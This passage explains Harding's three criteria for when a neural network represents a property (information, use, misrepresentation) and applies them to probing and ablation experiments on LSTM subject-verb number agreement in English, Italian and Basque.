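They also edited the state towards the classifier's answer whenever the model gave a different one. This raised overall accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3% at the end of training, but lowered it slightly at step 8,000. The trained model can therefore respond to the corrected information, but the result doesn't show that its normal answer depends on the same direction.

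The argument also applies to the Basque classifiers that recovered a noun's number after the LSTM had predicted the wrong suffix. The suffix scores may also have reflected the right number, but too weakly for the correct suffix to score highest.

### Harding's criteria for representation

The tests for use and misrepresentation that Harding proposes belong to a philosophical account of when a network represents a property. A pattern of states represents a property in a given task if it meets three criteria:

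- Information: the states carry information about the property.
- Use: the network uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: a state could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

A classifier can show that information can be read from a network's hidden states. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, the subject's number has 1 bit of uncertainty. If a classifier predicts the number from the hidden states with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.45 bits on new sentences, the states carry at least 0.55 bits of information about it, and a better classifier might find more.

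To show that a model uses some information, an experiment has to reduce that information and make the output worse in the expected way. If a model gives *is* a probability of 99% and *are* 1%, removing information about grammatical number should bring both close to 50%. A shift to 99% *was* and 1% *were* would also make the output worse in some sentences, but it would not show whether the model uses number. The artificial letter task shows why Harding wants researchers to check an edit against more than one classifier.

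Harding presents the criteria as building blocks for a theory, and treats the evidence for them as a matter of degree. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts them as its definition of representation. The criteria are stricter than much scientific usage. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort accounts of representation by whether they require only information, information in a usable form, or information that the system uses. Harding's account is of the third kind.

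One objection is that the account ties representation to a single task. *Representation in large language models* compares a representation to a map of Toronto, which explains why its owner can travel between any two parts of the city, not just along one route. If a network's record of number helps with verbs, pronouns and summaries, a separate claim for each task misses what they have in common. This is a fair point about explanation, but experiments usually test one task at a time. In the invented two-unit network, saying that the network represents number would hide the fact that S carries number for pronouns but has no effect on verbs.

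The map also shows why the same paper leaves out misrepresentation. A traveller who consistently holds an accurate map upside down will get lost, and one who stays on the highways can manage with a map that is wrong about every other road. Whether a system succeeds depends on how it uses the map as well as on whether the map is right. Harding can accept this because the criterion requires only that a state could be wrong, not that every error comes from a wrong state.

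A more serious, practical difficulty is that the few classifiers a researcher trains may be a poor sample of all the plausible ones. The regression results suggest that a family of accurate linear classifiers could all favour the same inert direction. Later parts of the network may also compensate for an edit, which would make information that the network uses look unused. Harding proposes checking the effect on the next layer's prediction as well as on the final output.

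### Does the LSTM represent subject number?

The information criterion is the easiest to meet. In sentences where the English LSTM chose the right verb, classifiers predicted the subject's grammatical number from the LSTM's second layer, two words before the verb, with 92% accuracy.

The best evidence that the model uses number information is the ablation of unit 776, which lowered accuracy on sentences like *the boys near the car greet* from 92% to 48%. That is close to the 50% expected if the ablation had removed number information, and accuracy on singular subjects was largely unaffected, which makes general damage less likely. The experiment does not meet Harding's full test, because the researchers did not use classifiers to check that other properties survived. The matching result for unit 988 is harder to classify, because ablation sets the unit to zero, which is probably its normal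 value after a plural subject.

The evidence for misrepresentation is weaker. The 2018 gradient edit corrected only a minority of the errors, and Harding describes it as an approximate correction that relies on a single classifier. Whether the network misrepresents the number also depends on which part is examined. The long-range units are reportedly almost always right when the model errs, so they may represent the number correctly while the second layer as a whole, when passed through the output weights, favours the wrong one.

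The English ablations also don't show whether the units represent the number of the subject or of the first noun, because the subject is always the first noun in the templates used. Harding accepts that if two properties can't be separated, there may be no fact about which one a state represents, but Italian sentences like *the son says that the boy loves* do separate these two. In such sentences, the main number unit returned to about zero after *says* and then stored the number of *boy*, which a unit that stored the first noun's number would not do.
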